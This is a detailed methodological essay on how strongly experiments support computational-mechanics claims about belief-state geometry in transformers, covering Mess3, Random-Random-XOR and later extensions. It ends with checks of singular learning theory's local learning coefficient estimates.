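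| Conditional fit | Strong only if the theory already has good support | No support from the data that settled the choice | Every adjustable number or choice adds to the risk | Supports one version of the theory, on condition that the core has other support | Low for the theory if some setting would probably have fitted anyway |
| Later explanation | As strong as the independent reasons for the explanation | Little or none if the result shaped the explanation | High risk, especially if the explanation adds assumptions | Supports the core only if the theorist did not need the result | Low if the theorist would have explained any outcome |
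| Unpredicted finding | No support for the theory, which did not imply it | No support for the way the theorist derives predictions | Chance patterns are likely if the researcher measured many things | No support for the core | Can be high for the finding itself |

These classes do not form a simple ranking. A dated prediction that a network's loss will fall during training is almost certain to succeed under any theory, so its success is little evidence for any one of them. An undated derivation of an exact and surprising number can be much stronger evidence. The shift in Mercury's perihelion was known before Einstein explained it, but it can still strongly support his theory if he really did reach the theory without using it. A dated record, such as a preregistration, removes doubt about whether the researcher used the result, but the prediction may still have been easy to get right.

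Each claim is classified separately, so one experiment can support claims in several classes. In the two-slit experiment, the wavelength is a conditional fit, while the even spacing of the remaining fringes is an undated derivation. Similarly, a researcher might choose a layer by looking at the data and then find a detailed shape in it that the choice of layer could not easily have produced. Later work can also add claims in a different class. If a researcher finds an unexpected structure in one network, works out from the theory where it should appear in another, and records the answer before training the second network, the new result is a dated prediction, though the original finding remains unpredicted.

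## The predicted fractal of belief states in a small transformer

In the best-known experiment of computational mechanics on neural networks, Shai and colleagues calculated the belief states that an ideal observer of a small machine would pass through, which form a set of points. They then trained a transformer on the machine's output and looked for the same arrangement of points in its residual stream. They looked in the last layer and found it there for a machine called Mess3, but for one called Random-Random-XOR they found it only after joining all the layers.

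### The Mess3 process

Mess3 has three hidden states and emits three tokens, A, B and C. Each token is the most likely output of one state. At each step the machine stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the most likely token for the state it is now in with probability 0.85, and each of the others with probability 0.075. Its output therefore has long stretches of mostly one token. An observer who sees a B after several As can't tell whether the machine has changed state or has emitted a less likely token from the same state.

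Bayes' rule gives the observer's belief after any string of tokens. The table also shows the odds the observer should give for the next token.

| Tokens so far | Belief in the states favouring A, B, C | Probability that A, B, C comes next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| A | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.674, 0.163, 0.163 |
| A, A | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 0.756, 0.122, 0.122 |
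| A, B | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 0.348, 0.504, 0.148 |

Repeating these updates produces the fractal. Seeing an A maps the triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller triangle, closer to the corner for the state that favours A. B and C do the same at the other two corners. Tokens can arrive in any order, so each small triangle contains smaller copies of all three, and so on without end.

Riechers gave Filan a rule for predicting which machines produce a fractal. No fractal appears if, in the smallest machine that generates the data, the current state and the next token determine the next state. Otherwise, as with Mess3, the belief states generally form a fractal.

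### The match

The transformer had four layers, a residual stream of 64 dimensions and a context window of ten tokens. The number of attention heads per layer is uncertain, because Shai and colleagues report four in the April 2024 blog post that announced the result and one in the appendix to the later paper. They trained the transformer by SGD on batches of 64 fresh sequences and gave it no information about the hidden states.

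After training, they ran every possible input through the network and recorded the last layer of the residual stream at each position. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and constant c that minimise

Σ ‖b − (Wa + c)‖²,

where a is the list of 64 activations for a context and b is the correct belief state for that context. When they plotted Wa + c for every context, the points formed a recognisable copy of the fractal.

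The mean squared error was 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale where 1 is certainty. In contexts of two tokens, the best guess from the last token alone has a mean squared error of about 0.021 per probability, roughly fifty times as large. The transformer must therefore have combined information from several tokens, weighted more or less as Bayes' rule requires.

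An error of 0.02 also limits how much of the fractal the experiment can confirm, because copies of the pattern much smaller than that blur together. Riechers told Filan that the blur should worsen the network's predictions only slightly, since nearby belief states lead to similar predictions.

The substantive finding is that the three probabilities can be read linearly from the transformer's activations. The fractal is a striking way to display this, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The correct beliefs themselves form a fractal, so if one linear map recovers them for every context, the plotted points must form it too.

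### Controls for the linear map

Shai and colleagues ran three controls to check that the match was not an artefact of the regression.

The researchers repeated the regression on checkpoints saved during training. The fractal lacked detail at first and sharpened gradually as the error fell. The architecture and the regression method were the same at every checkpoint, so neither produces the shape by itself. The early checkpoints also serve as a nearly untrained baseline, which matters because even an untrained transformer almost always gives different inputs different activations. The information is therefore there from the beginning, and training changes how easily a linear map can extract it.

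They also fitted the map on 20% of the contexts and tested it on the other 80%, repeating the random split 1,000 times. The error was about the same as for the full regression. Overfitting was unlikely for Mess3 anyway, because the map has only 65 coefficients for each probability and there are 88,572 possible contexts of up to ten tokens.

The last control kept the fractal but shuffled which belief state went with each context. The regression then sent every context to the centre of the triangle, because least squares predicts the average when the inputs carry no information about the targets. So a linear map cannot turn arbitrary activations into a fractal.

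The three controls test whether the match is real, but they don't determine what the network represents, because a network that tracked something closely related to the belief states would also have passed them.

### What the documents establish

In the April post, which also reports the result, Shai and colleagues call the fractal an "a priori and specific theoretical prediction". They also put the prediction first in the abstract of the version presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, where they write that they "anticipate and then find" the belief states. No known document older than the experiment records the prediction, so the Mess3 result is an undated derivation.

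The prediction is strong because the fractal could not be adjusted to fit the activations. Once someone has chosen the machine, its probability tables fix every belief state, and Simplex (2025) notes that the geometry can be derived analytically. Marzen and Crutchfield had already defined Mess3 in an earlier paper, and the updating rule had also been published.

Shai and colleagues had other choices, but picked Mess3 because its belief states form a fractal, which they thought would make the prediction hard to satisfy by accident. That is a good reason, and it doesn't depend on how the network turned out. They had also tried other machines, and write that the theory continued to work on them. Under limitations, however, they mention experiments "not presented here" in which the last layer did not represent the belief states well. The announcement therefore left out the cases in which the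 last layer, the simplest place to look, was not the right one. The paper that followed in May included one of them.

The linearity of the match was an unpredicted finding, since the theory of prediction does not imply it. Riechers told Filan that he had expected to find the geometry in at least a stretched form, and called the linear result "too good to be true".

### The rival explanation: next-token probabilities

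A network trained to predict the next token must represent something about that token. Mess3 is a poor test of the more interesting claim that the network represents the full belief state, including differences that matter only for later tokens.

The table of probabilities shows why. A machine in the state that favours A emits an A next with probability 0.7725, and a machine in either of the other states does so with probability 0.11375. An observer's probability that A comes next is therefore

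0.11375 + 0.65875 × (belief in the state that favours A),

and the same formula holds for B and C. Next-token probabilities are just the belief states shrunk towards the centre of the triangle, to about two-thirds of their original size. They form the same fractal. Any linear map that recovers the beliefs from the activations also recovers the next-token probabilities, after one multiplication and one addition, and the reverse is equally true. No linear regression can tell the two hypotheses apart on this process.

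The training task also largely guarantees the result. To make predictions, a transformer rescales its last layer, applies a linear map to get a score for each token, then exponentiates the scores and normalizes them to sum to one. In a perfect predictor, the scores must equal the logarithms of the next-token probabilities plus a constant shared by all tokens. The rescaled last layer must therefore contain a linear image of those logarithms.

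Taking logarithms bends the triangle only slightly. Along the straight line from the middle of one side, through the centre, to the opposite corner, the log-odds of the token favoured at that corner against either of the others rise by 1.36 over the first third and 1.92 over the rest. Without any bending, they would rise by 1.09 and 2.18. Any network that predicts Mess3 perfectly therefore has a slightly bent copy of the fractal in its last layer, even if it tracks nothing beyond the next token. The experiment could still have failed to find a straight copy, or the network could have failed to learn the task, but neither failure would have counted much against the theory of belief states.

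In the April post, Shai and colleagues use the Zero-One-Random process, in which several belief states give the same next-token probabilities, to explain why belief states differ from those probabilities. Their experiment, however, uses Mess3, in which no two belief states give the same next-token probabilities. In Mayo's terms, the test was not severe for the claim that the network represents information about tokens beyond the next one, since a network that represented only next-token probabilities would have passed equally well.

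### Random-Random-XOR

The paper therefore depends heavily on its other process. Random-Random-XOR repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states, which lie in a four-dimensional simplex. With only two tokens, a next-token prediction is a single number, so all possible predictions lie on a line. Fitting the 36 belief states onto that line would lose most of their arrangement.

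A network that kept only next-token odds could not distinguish some situations that call for different predictions about later tokens. Suppose one observer knows that the machine is about to start a new group of three bits, another knows that the first bit of the group was 0, and another knows that it was 1. All three should give even odds for the next bit. But the observer who saw a 0 knows that the bit after next will repeat the next one, the observer who saw a 1 knows that it will be the opposite, and the observer at the start of a group knows nothing about it.

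This time the belief states could easily have been missing. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens at any point, so it might have computed each deterministic bit only when predicting it, without tracking its position in the meantime.

Shai and colleagues did not find the geometry when they ran the regression on the last layer or any other single layer. When they concatenated the activations from all the layers and ran the regression on those, the activations clustered around the right points for the 36 belief states.

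To compare the two explanations, they measured the distances between the network's representations of pairs of belief states. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in the distances in the network, while distances between next-token probabilities explained 31%. For Mess3, both correlations were high, as expected from the shrunken triangle.

The gap between 0.95 and 0.31 is good evidence that the network represents more than next-token probabilities, but it overstates how well the experiment confirms the geometry. The regression was fitted to bring the activations as close as possible to the true belief states, and Shai and colleagues do not specify whether they measured the distances before or after this fit. If they measured them after, the high correlation with the true distances is partly a result of the fit, and the low correlation with next-token distances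 mostly reflects a property of the process.

The regression also had much more freedom to fit the data than it did for Mess3. Random-Random-XOR can produce only 1,046 different contexts of up to ten tokens. Joining four layers gives at least 256 activations per context, so the map has at least 257 coefficients for each probability. That is about one coefficient for every four contexts, compared with one for every 1,363 for Mess3. The paper reports the 20/80 split and the shuffle for Mess3, but they would be far more informative for Random-Random-XOR.

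Having only 36 targets makes this problem worse. If the network gave every context with the same belief state identical activations, and the resulting 36 points were in general position in the 256-dimensional space, a linear map could move them to any 36 positions, including a random scatter. Real activations are noisier, so a good fit is not automatic, but the result is still better evidence that the network distinguishes 36 kinds of context than that it arranges them in the predicted shape. A suitable control would keep each group of contexts together and shuffle only which belief state the group is assigned to. If the regression fitted the shuffled arrangement as well as the true one, the fit would not support the predicted geometry.

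Shai and colleagues published one check that counts against pure overfitting, a supplementary plot of the regression error against the network's loss for both processes. The error falls as the network gets better at predicting, even though the number of coefficients stays the same. Training on Random-Random-XOR therefore makes the belief states easier to recover by regression.

Mess3 has so many different belief states that a linear map could hardly reproduce their arrangement by chance, but its next-token probabilities have the same arrangement. Random-Random-XOR separates belief states from next-token probabilities, but its evidence for the arrangement is weaker, and the analysis required a different choice of layers.

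### The choice of layers

Shai and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that their framework "does not say that they must be represented in the final layer". They explain that a distinction between belief states is useless in the last layer if it doesn't affect the next token, because only the next-token prediction comes after that layer and later positions in the text cannot read from it. The geometry should therefore survive to the last layer for Mess3, where every distinction affects the next token, but need not for Random-Random-XOR, where many distinctions do not.

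The defence is sound but limited. The hypothesis was always that the layers together hold the information needed for ideal prediction, and on that reading the joined layers are the natural place to test it. Finding the geometry in all the layers joined is also less suspicious than finding it in, say, layers two and three alone, because there is only one way to join them all.

But the researchers reached the explanation after seeing the result. Shai told Filan that "we were not looking for that finding" and that they realised in hindsight that the theory explains it. The wording of the April post fits this account, since it introduces the explanation with "We think this occurs because". In the paper, about a month later, the same reasoning comes before the measurements and reads as an expectation, so someone who read only the paper could easily take it for a prediction.

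Before training the network, the researchers had the information they needed to predict that the last layer might lose the geometry. Riechers and Crutchfield had analysed Random-Random-XOR in 2018, and the paper cites their work for the fact that many of the process's belief states share the same next-token odds.

However, the theory could have predicted only that the last layer might lack the full geometry, because a last layer that contained it would also have fit the theory. Riechers told Filan that he did not understand why the network discards the distinctions, since nothing stops them from persisting. The explanation also doesn't cover why each of the earlier layers lacks the full geometry. Filan suggested that each layer might deal with a token one step further ahead, but Riechers replied that it couldn't be that simple, because a network with N layers could then handle only processes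 whose memory reached back N tokens.

The claims about Random-Random-XOR therefore fall into four classes.

| Claim | What the theory implied | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The network distinguishes belief states with the same next-token odds | It should, if the layers together hold what an ideal predictor needs | Undated derivation |
| The last layer lacks the full geometry | Either outcome was possible | Later explanation |
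| Every other single layer lacks it too | Nothing | Unpredicted finding |
| A linear map recovers the geometry from the joined layers | The information should be somewhere, in some form | Conditional fit |

Some independent evidence supports the explanation. Shai and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pal and colleagues, who were not testing computational mechanics, found that information about far-off tokens peaks in the middle layers of transformers trained on ordinary language. This agrees with the idea that networks discard such information in their final layers.

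But the paper doesn't test whether the last layer merges exactly those belief states that share the same next-token probabilities, as its explanation implies. Without that test, the explanation is only an after-the-fact fix, because a poor overall fit is equally compatible with a last layer that has lost information at random.

It is harder to say what result would have counted against the theory. If the joined layers had also failed, a researcher could have concluded that the trained network stored the belief states in some other form, since Goldstein's hand-built transformer solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing them linearly. The failure would have refuted the hypothesis of linear storage but not the claim about optimal prediction.

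### Replications and remaining tests

Later experiments have reproduced the basic results. A 2025 replication of Random-Random-XOR used a transformer with four layers, four attention heads per layer, and no layer normalisation (the rescaling step). It reached 89% of optimal performance (the lowest possible loss divided by the network's loss). The replication combined the activations from all the layers from the start, as Shai and colleagues had ended up doing, and recovered the geometry. A researcher who decides beforehand to use all the layers no longer chooses the layer by its fit, but the large number of coefficients remains a problem.

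Another 2025 experiment found the Mess3 fractal in the last layer of a three-layer network trained on sequences of 100 tokens instead of ten, so the match evidently doesn't depend on the original architecture or the short window. The ambiguity of Mess3 remains, though, because a different network trained on the same process must still produce the same next-token probabilities. *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, 2024) reports that transformers also form intermediate fractals that differ from the belief state geometry.

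In an earlier replication, at a hackathon in June 2024, Keenan Pepper trained recurrent networks on the processes from the original experiments. Shai and colleagues report that the belief state geometry appeared in the networks' hidden states. The theorem about optimal prediction applies directly to recurrent networks, so finding the geometry there is less surprising than finding it in a transformer, and not finding it would have been more damaging to the theory.

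All these processes are tiny. The original experiments used machines with three to five states and two or three tokens, and the original paper acknowledges that for natural language the simplex would have far more dimensions than the residual stream. The original experiments also tested only where the belief states lie, not whether the network moves from one to the next as the updating rule requires.

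Shai reviewed his April post about 600 days after publishing it. His most concrete regret was leaving out Random-Random-XOR, which he considered the more direct test of whether the network represents anything beyond the next token. He said Simplex now had a team trying to break the theory, partly by testing more precisely whether networks represent the far future or only the next token.

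## New predictions from the revised theory of belief states

In 2024 Shai and colleagues found belief states in trained transformers but did not explain how a transformer could compute them. Researchers at Simplex and elsewhere have since extended the theory to cover how attention works, how predictions improve as a network reads more text, and more complicated sources of data. By Lakatos's criterion, these extensions were progress only if they implied new facts that experiments then confirmed.

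### Recurrent updating and parallel attention

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, whereas a transformer's attention layers let every position collect information from all earlier positions at once. An attention head (one of the units in such a layer) computes a vector (the OV vector) from what each earlier position holds, then adds up these vectors, weighted by its attention to each position. In the first layer, a position holds little more than its own token, so a single head can't account for how the tokens interact.

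Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what remains of belief updating under this restriction:

constrained belief = π + Σₛ [Pr(current state | token s alone) − π].

Here π is the belief before any token arrives, and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. Each token contributes the correction to π that the observer would make after seeing only that token. The correction fades with time because the machine may have changed state since the token arrived. If x is the probability that Mess3 moves to each of the other two states, the correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step. In the original experiment, x is 0.05, so this factor is 0.85.

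| Tokens so far | Exact belief in the states favouring A, B, C | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 1.289, −0.145, −0.145 |
| A, B | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 0.514, 0.630, −0.145 |

An ideal observer who has seen one A learns little from a second, but the constrained equation counts both almost in full. Its results can fall outside the triangle, so they are not always valid probabilities. They still form a fractal, but its shape differs from that of the exact fractal.

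Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 processes with many settings. They then plotted the activations at two points, after attention and after the MLP, the part of the layer that transforms each position separately. The activations after the MLP formed the familiar belief state geometry. The activations before it formed another fractal, which resembled the constrained one. The researchers made the plots with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. Unlike a regression, this method does not use the correct beliefs, so the researchers did not fit the plots to the theory, apart from a slight rotation in some cases.

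### Whether the equation or the fractal came first

In a post about its 2025 projects, Simplex puts the derivation first. The researchers restrict the updating equation, obtain a new geometry, and conclude that this geometry should appear before the first MLP if the theory is correct. The research papers suggest the opposite order. In the 2024 workshop abstract, Piotrowski reports finding the intermediate fractals and the process that forms them, and connecting that process to the constrained equations. The 2025 paper also starts from the fractals and describes them as "previously unexpected structure". The fractals were therefore not predicted, and the constrained equation explained them later.

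The same is true of the attention pattern. Piotrowski and colleagues observed that attention to a token n places back was roughly proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. They recognised 1 − 3x as an eigenvalue of the machine's transition table, which encouraged them to assume that the first layer performs the constrained update. The explanation still predicts a specific rate of decay, because the experimenter's choice of machine fixes x and leaves nothing to adjust. When x is 0.15, for example, attention must fall to 55% of its previous value with each step back.

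From this assumption the researchers derived that all OV vectors for the same token should point in the same direction, and that their lengths should vary inversely with the attention they receive from the next position. The embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, should lie along the same directions. These predictions largely matched the trained network when the researchers put its own attention weights into the formulas. The derivations are undated. They also add less evidence than their number suggests, because if attention depends only on distance and the total matches the constrained belief in every context, the separate terms are almost certain to match too.

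The best new consequence of the revised theory is that a transformer needs more than one attention head when x is greater than 1/3. Above that value, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's correction changes sign at every step. At x = 0.5, the correction is multiplied by −0.5 after one step, 0.25 after two and −0.125 after three. One head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative, but two heads with opposite OV vectors can. In the experiments, one-head transformers learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse, and adding a second head fixed both problems. Nothing in the 2024 account had suggested such a threshold. Extra heads often help a network for other reasons, so the strongest evidence would be finding that one-head networks begin to fail just as x passes 1/3. This derivation is also undated.

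Piotrowski and colleagues acknowledge several deviations. The constrained geometry fits closely when α, the probability that a state emits its favoured token, is between 0.2 and 0.6, and the fit gradually worsens outside that range. The original Mess3 process, with α = 0.85, lies outside it. The range also includes α = 1/3, where the tokens reveal nothing about the state. Near that value, exact updating is itself almost a sum of separate corrections, so part of the close fit comes from values where the exact and constrained equations are hard to tell apart. At the first two positions, the embeddings point opposite to the derived direction, and the researchers do not know why. They also have no equation for how the MLP transforms the constrained fractal into the exact one. In the version published at ICML, they add networks with several layers, in which the later layers refine the constrained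 beliefs.

### Myopic entropy and the 29 coins

A trained language model usually predicts better as it reads further into a text, although its weights no longer change. Researchers call this in-context learning. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, calculated how the loss should depend on the position in the text. Their target is the myopic entropy,

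h(ℓ) = average of −log Q(token ℓ | the ℓ − 1 tokens before it),

where Q is the true probability. This is the uncertainty that an ideal observer still has about token ℓ. No predictor can achieve a lower average loss at that position, and only a predictor that gives the true probabilities can match it. As training proceeds, the network's loss at every position should therefore fall towards h(ℓ).

In the main experiment, each training sequence records the flips of a single coin, drawn at random from a bag of N coins with evenly spaced biases. With 29 coins, the probability of heads ranges from 1/30 to 29/30. After training, the researchers gave the network sequences from the fair coin. The lowest possible average loss on a fair coin is 1 bit per flip, and the network starts at that level because heads and tails are equally likely across the bag as a whole. If the first flip is heads, a coin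 biased towards heads becomes more likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of another head is then 0.656, which is too high for a fair coin. The expected loss rises to 1.073 bits after one flip and 1.094 after three, then falls back towards 1 as the share of heads approaches one half.

The trained transformers showed this temporary rise, and it was larger when the bag held more coins. This contradicts the simple expectation that more context always helps, but any accurate predictor must behave this way, however it represents its beliefs internally. The experiment is therefore a good test of the network's predictions but a poor test of belief state geometry, because a missing rise would have suggested that the network had not learned the task.

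Riechers and colleagues also derived a power law for the case of many coins. Averaged over all the coins, the loss at context length ℓ exceeds its long-run value by about 1/(2ℓ) nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so doubling the context halves the excess. They credit earlier research, including a 2001 paper by Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, with showing that mixtures of this kind generally produce power laws. This general result predates the experiment, so it is the closest thing here to a dated prediction, although it was about ideal observers, not transformers.

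The derivation of the exact curve for the fair coin is undated, and the fit depended on starting every sequence with a special marker. Without the marker, networks with two layers and with five failed to match the curve even approximately at the first few positions, which is where the rise peaks with 29 coins. Riechers and colleagues suggest that the marker gives the network something to attend to when nothing else is useful, but this explanation came after the result. The curve also describes only a fully trained network, and they leave the question of how training approaches it to future work.

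### Quantum and post-quantum beliefs

The 2024 account placed beliefs in a simplex because the states of a hidden Markov model exclude one another. Researchers at Simplex saw no reason why a residual stream, which can hold any list of numbers, should be limited in this way. The more general theory uses the same updating rule but allows the tables and belief vectors to contain numbers that are not probabilities, provided that every sequence of tokens still has a valid probability.

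Some data sources have a small generator of this general kind but no finite hidden Markov model. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on two of them. A single quantum bit can generate the Bloch Walk process, whose belief states lie in a flat disc. No finite quantum system can generate the Moon process, whose belief states form curved bands, but a generator with a three-number state can. "Quantum" refers only to the mathematics of the generator, and the networks were ordinary transformers and recurrent networks.

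The researchers compared this minimal geometry with that of a classical model that uses only the last three tokens. They mapped the activations linearly onto each geometry and checked whether the mapping reproduced the angles between pairs of belief states.

| Process | R² for the minimal geometry | R² for the three-token model |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 (classical) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk (quantum) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
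| Moon (post-quantum) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

Randomly initialised networks fitted the minimal geometries badly, so the match came from training. The comparison with the classical rival, a three-token model, is less impressive because the rival was weak. Once an observer has seen three tokens, the model is in a known state, so the observer's beliefs sit at the corners of a simplex. Any two contexts then count as either identical or completely unrelated, and a network that treats some contexts as more alike than others will fit this geometry badly. The rival also did worse on Mess3, where the correct geometry is itself classical. The researchers reasonably chose three tokens because this gives 4³ = 64 memory states for Bloch Walk, which matches the width of the networks.

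The prediction followed from the general theory before anyone fitted a map, so it is an undated derivation. It was also new, because the 2024 account would have required infinitely many dimensions for both processes.

### Data made of several parts

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, February 2026) compared two geometries more evenly. The researchers ran three Mess3 and two Bloch Walk processes side by side and merged their five outputs into one token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the training data showed that a token had parts. The belief about each process needs three numbers, two of which can vary freely. A network could track every combination jointly, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or keep five separate beliefs, which takes 5 × 2 = 10.

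Both options allow perfect prediction, so the theory of optimal prediction does not favour either. The researchers added the hypothesis that transformers tend to learn separate beliefs, and listed three consequences: the activations should occupy about 10 dimensions, the directions used for each process should be at right angles to those used for the others, and the tendency should persist even when separate beliefs make predictions worse.

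After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas the joint geometry would have needed 135. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint geometry. Networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results, and these are the meaningful test because they had enough room for it. The directions for the five processes were nearly but not exactly at right angles.

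The output layer could also explain the low dimension. When the parts are independent, the log-probability of a combined token is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts. A transformer computes these values linearly from its last layer, so that layer needs two directions for each three-valued part and three for each four-valued part, or 12 in all. A network that stored only what it needed for its next output would therefore look factored too. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that in these processes each belief corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities. The experiment on Bloch Walk therefore has the same weakness as the original Mess3 experiment.

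To test the third consequence, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. At every noise level, the networks' activations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was strong, the networks later used more dimensions to predict better. This supports the hypothesis about training, but only as an early preference. In small recurrent networks the dimension matched the prediction, but larger ones spread their activations more widely.

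Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the idea to two agents that respond to each other's actions. They proved that an observer who starts with independent beliefs about the agents can keep those beliefs separate, despite the feedback. If each agent has three states and one of them has three possible actions, separate beliefs need 10 dimensions instead of 26. Linear maps recovered the network's beliefs about both agents with R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct new values, though this worked less well for some other processes. They also predicted that merging tokens into coarser categories could destroy the separation, and found that it did.

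Ehrlich's group is outside Simplex, but two of its members, Rosas and Boyd, also worked on the February paper. The general hypothesis that transformers keep separate beliefs was published nine months before *Beliefs in feedback*. The specific geometry for interacting agents first appeared together with its test, so no dated record shows that it was derived beforehand.

### Large language models

All these networks were tested on the same artificial data they were trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six pretrained language models prompts of 20,000 letters, generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of the hidden Markov models for the study, so the language models' training data is unlikely to have included sequences from these 30. The theorems do not cover this case, because a model that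 predicts its training data perfectly could still do badly on an unfamiliar source.

A linear map recovered the belief states from the best layer with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 on held-out positions. These scores are conditional fits because they depend on choosing the best layer. High scores are also easy to get. In three of the four families of machines, they stayed surprisingly high even for prompts in which each token depended on at most the one before it.

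A comparison with next-token probabilities is more informative. For two families, Wing and Strata, the activations revealed more about the belief states than the true next-token probabilities could. Across most machines and models, the size of this surplus correlated at 0.85 or higher with the size the theory implied. For Mess3 the surplus should be zero, and it was. A model that tracked only the next token would have failed this test, so the test is far more severe than the original Mess3 experiment. Its result is an undated derivation. The main reservation is that Balcells and colleagues selected machines with distinctive geometries that the models could predict well. In a wider range of settings, some machines showed no more belief information than short-memory sequences did.

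Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in a language model reading ordinary text. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so Levinson could not calculate in advance what shape to look for. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, and searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that together formed a simplex. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, position within the simplex predicted the next token better than any single feature did, on at least one of two sets of samples. None of three randomly assembled control groups met this standard.

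Three controls are too few for strong conclusions. If the five passes had been distributed at random among the 16 groups, all five would have been candidates about 29% of the time. Levinson also tried to steer the model's text by moving its activations towards a corner of each simplex, but the controls' scores overlapped with those of most candidates. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The theory had suggested that some such simplices might exist, but it did not predict these particular groups, such as the one concerning grammatical person.

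### Lakatos's test

Lakatos would judge the sequence by what each change to the theory newly implied.

| Change to the theory | What prompted it | New consequence that experiments bore out |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict updating to what attention can compute | An unexpected fractal | A second head is needed when x exceeds 1/3 |
| Include uncertainty about which source is active | A wish to explain in-context learning | Loss on a fair coin rises before it falls |
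| Allow beliefs outside the simplex | A question about the theory's own assumptions | Disc-shaped and curved geometries |
| Assume that training favours separate beliefs | Two geometries that allow equally good predictions | About 10 dimensions instead of 242 |
| Extend the theory from training data to prompts | Evidence that language models can predict such data | More belief information than next-token probabilities can supply |

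Only the first change began as a response to a finding that no one had expected from the theory. It would only have repaired the theory if the researchers had stopped at the fractal, but it also led to the result about attention heads. Every change implied something new, so the programme is theoretically progressive. It is also empirically progressive. The results about attention heads and language models are the most convincing evidence of this, because simpler explanations account equally well for the coin experiment and largely account for the 10 dimensions. For every row of the table, however, the specific consequence first appeared in the same document as its confirmation.

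The changes also had drawbacks. If beliefs may lie outside a simplex, a search like Levinson's that finds no simplices would not count against the theory. The successful experiments also rely on the assumption that training finds linear, compact and separate representations, and none of these properties follows from the theory of optimal prediction. Nor does that theory predict how a network will treat sequences held out of its training. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) makes this point and bases its hypothesis about such sequences on the transformer's architecture instead.

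## Numbers that singular learning theory fixes before measurement

A researcher can calculate every belief state of a small machine before training a network on its output. Singular learning theory rarely allows such a complete calculation, because exact values of the local learning coefficient (LLC) are hard to find. Kurumadani (2026) explains in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* that each model generally needs its own mathematical analysis, and that broadly applicable formulas for three-layer networks are still largely missing. A few models have formulas, and researchers have compared the calculated values with measurements. Some of these comparisons test only the measuring tool, and others test the theory itself, with mixed results.

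### Exact values as a check on the estimator

Deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn with no nonlinear step, are the best-understood singular networks. They are singular because many different sets of matrices have the same product. Aoyagi and Watanabe published exact learning coefficients for the two-matrix case in 2005, and Aoyagi later extended the results to deeper networks. Lau and colleagues checked their estimator of the learning coefficient against exact values for such networks.

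Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, ran a small check of the same kind. Each network takes in 100 numbers, compresses them to r numbers and expands these to 100 again. The product of its two matrices has rank r, and the 100 × 100 matrices of rank r form a smooth surface with r(200 − r) dimensions. The loss rises in that many directions and stays flat in the others, so

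λ = ½ r(200 − r).

With r = 50, the network has 10,000 weights. A regular model of that size would have an LLC of 5,000, but the formula gives 3,750 for this network.

Lakkapragada estimated the LLC at 20 values of r and fitted a curve whose main terms were −0.429r² + 87.342r. The exact curve is −0.5r² + 100r. The fitted curve has the right shape, but at r = 50 its main terms come to about 3,295, 12% below the exact value of 3,750. Lakkapragada says the fit matches cleanly. The estimates are accurate enough to show that one network is more degenerate than another, which is how Lau and colleagues recommend using the estimator, but not to confirm a theoretical value to within a few per cent.

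This comparison tests the estimator. The exact value follows from a theorem that holds whether or not SGD prefers degenerate solutions. If the estimates had been twice the exact value, Lakkapragada would have had reason to doubt the sampler, but not Watanabe's mathematics. Because the formula predates the measurement and has nothing to adjust, the match resembles a prediction made in advance, but only about the estimator.

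When no exact learning coefficient is known, an upper bound can still catch some wrong estimates. Kurumadani derives upper bounds for three-layer networks with many kinds of activation function. These match the known exact values for networks with one input but can be too high for networks with more. For example, in a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, whose target output is always zero, the bound is 2 when all the weights are zero. The exact coefficient there is 1.5, and half the number of weights is 4. Checking estimates against the bound would reveal a faulty sampler if it gave 3, but would miss the error if it gave 1.8.

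### How the sampler's settings change the estimate

The strength of the spring that holds the sampler near the trained weights, γ, affects the result in a way that is easy to calculate for a simple loss. Suppose that moving the weights a distance w in some direction raises the loss by ½hw². The exact contribution of this direction to the LLC is ½. After a long run, the sampler's average squared distance in this direction is 1/(nβh + γ), so the direction contributes

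½ × nβh / (nβh + γ).

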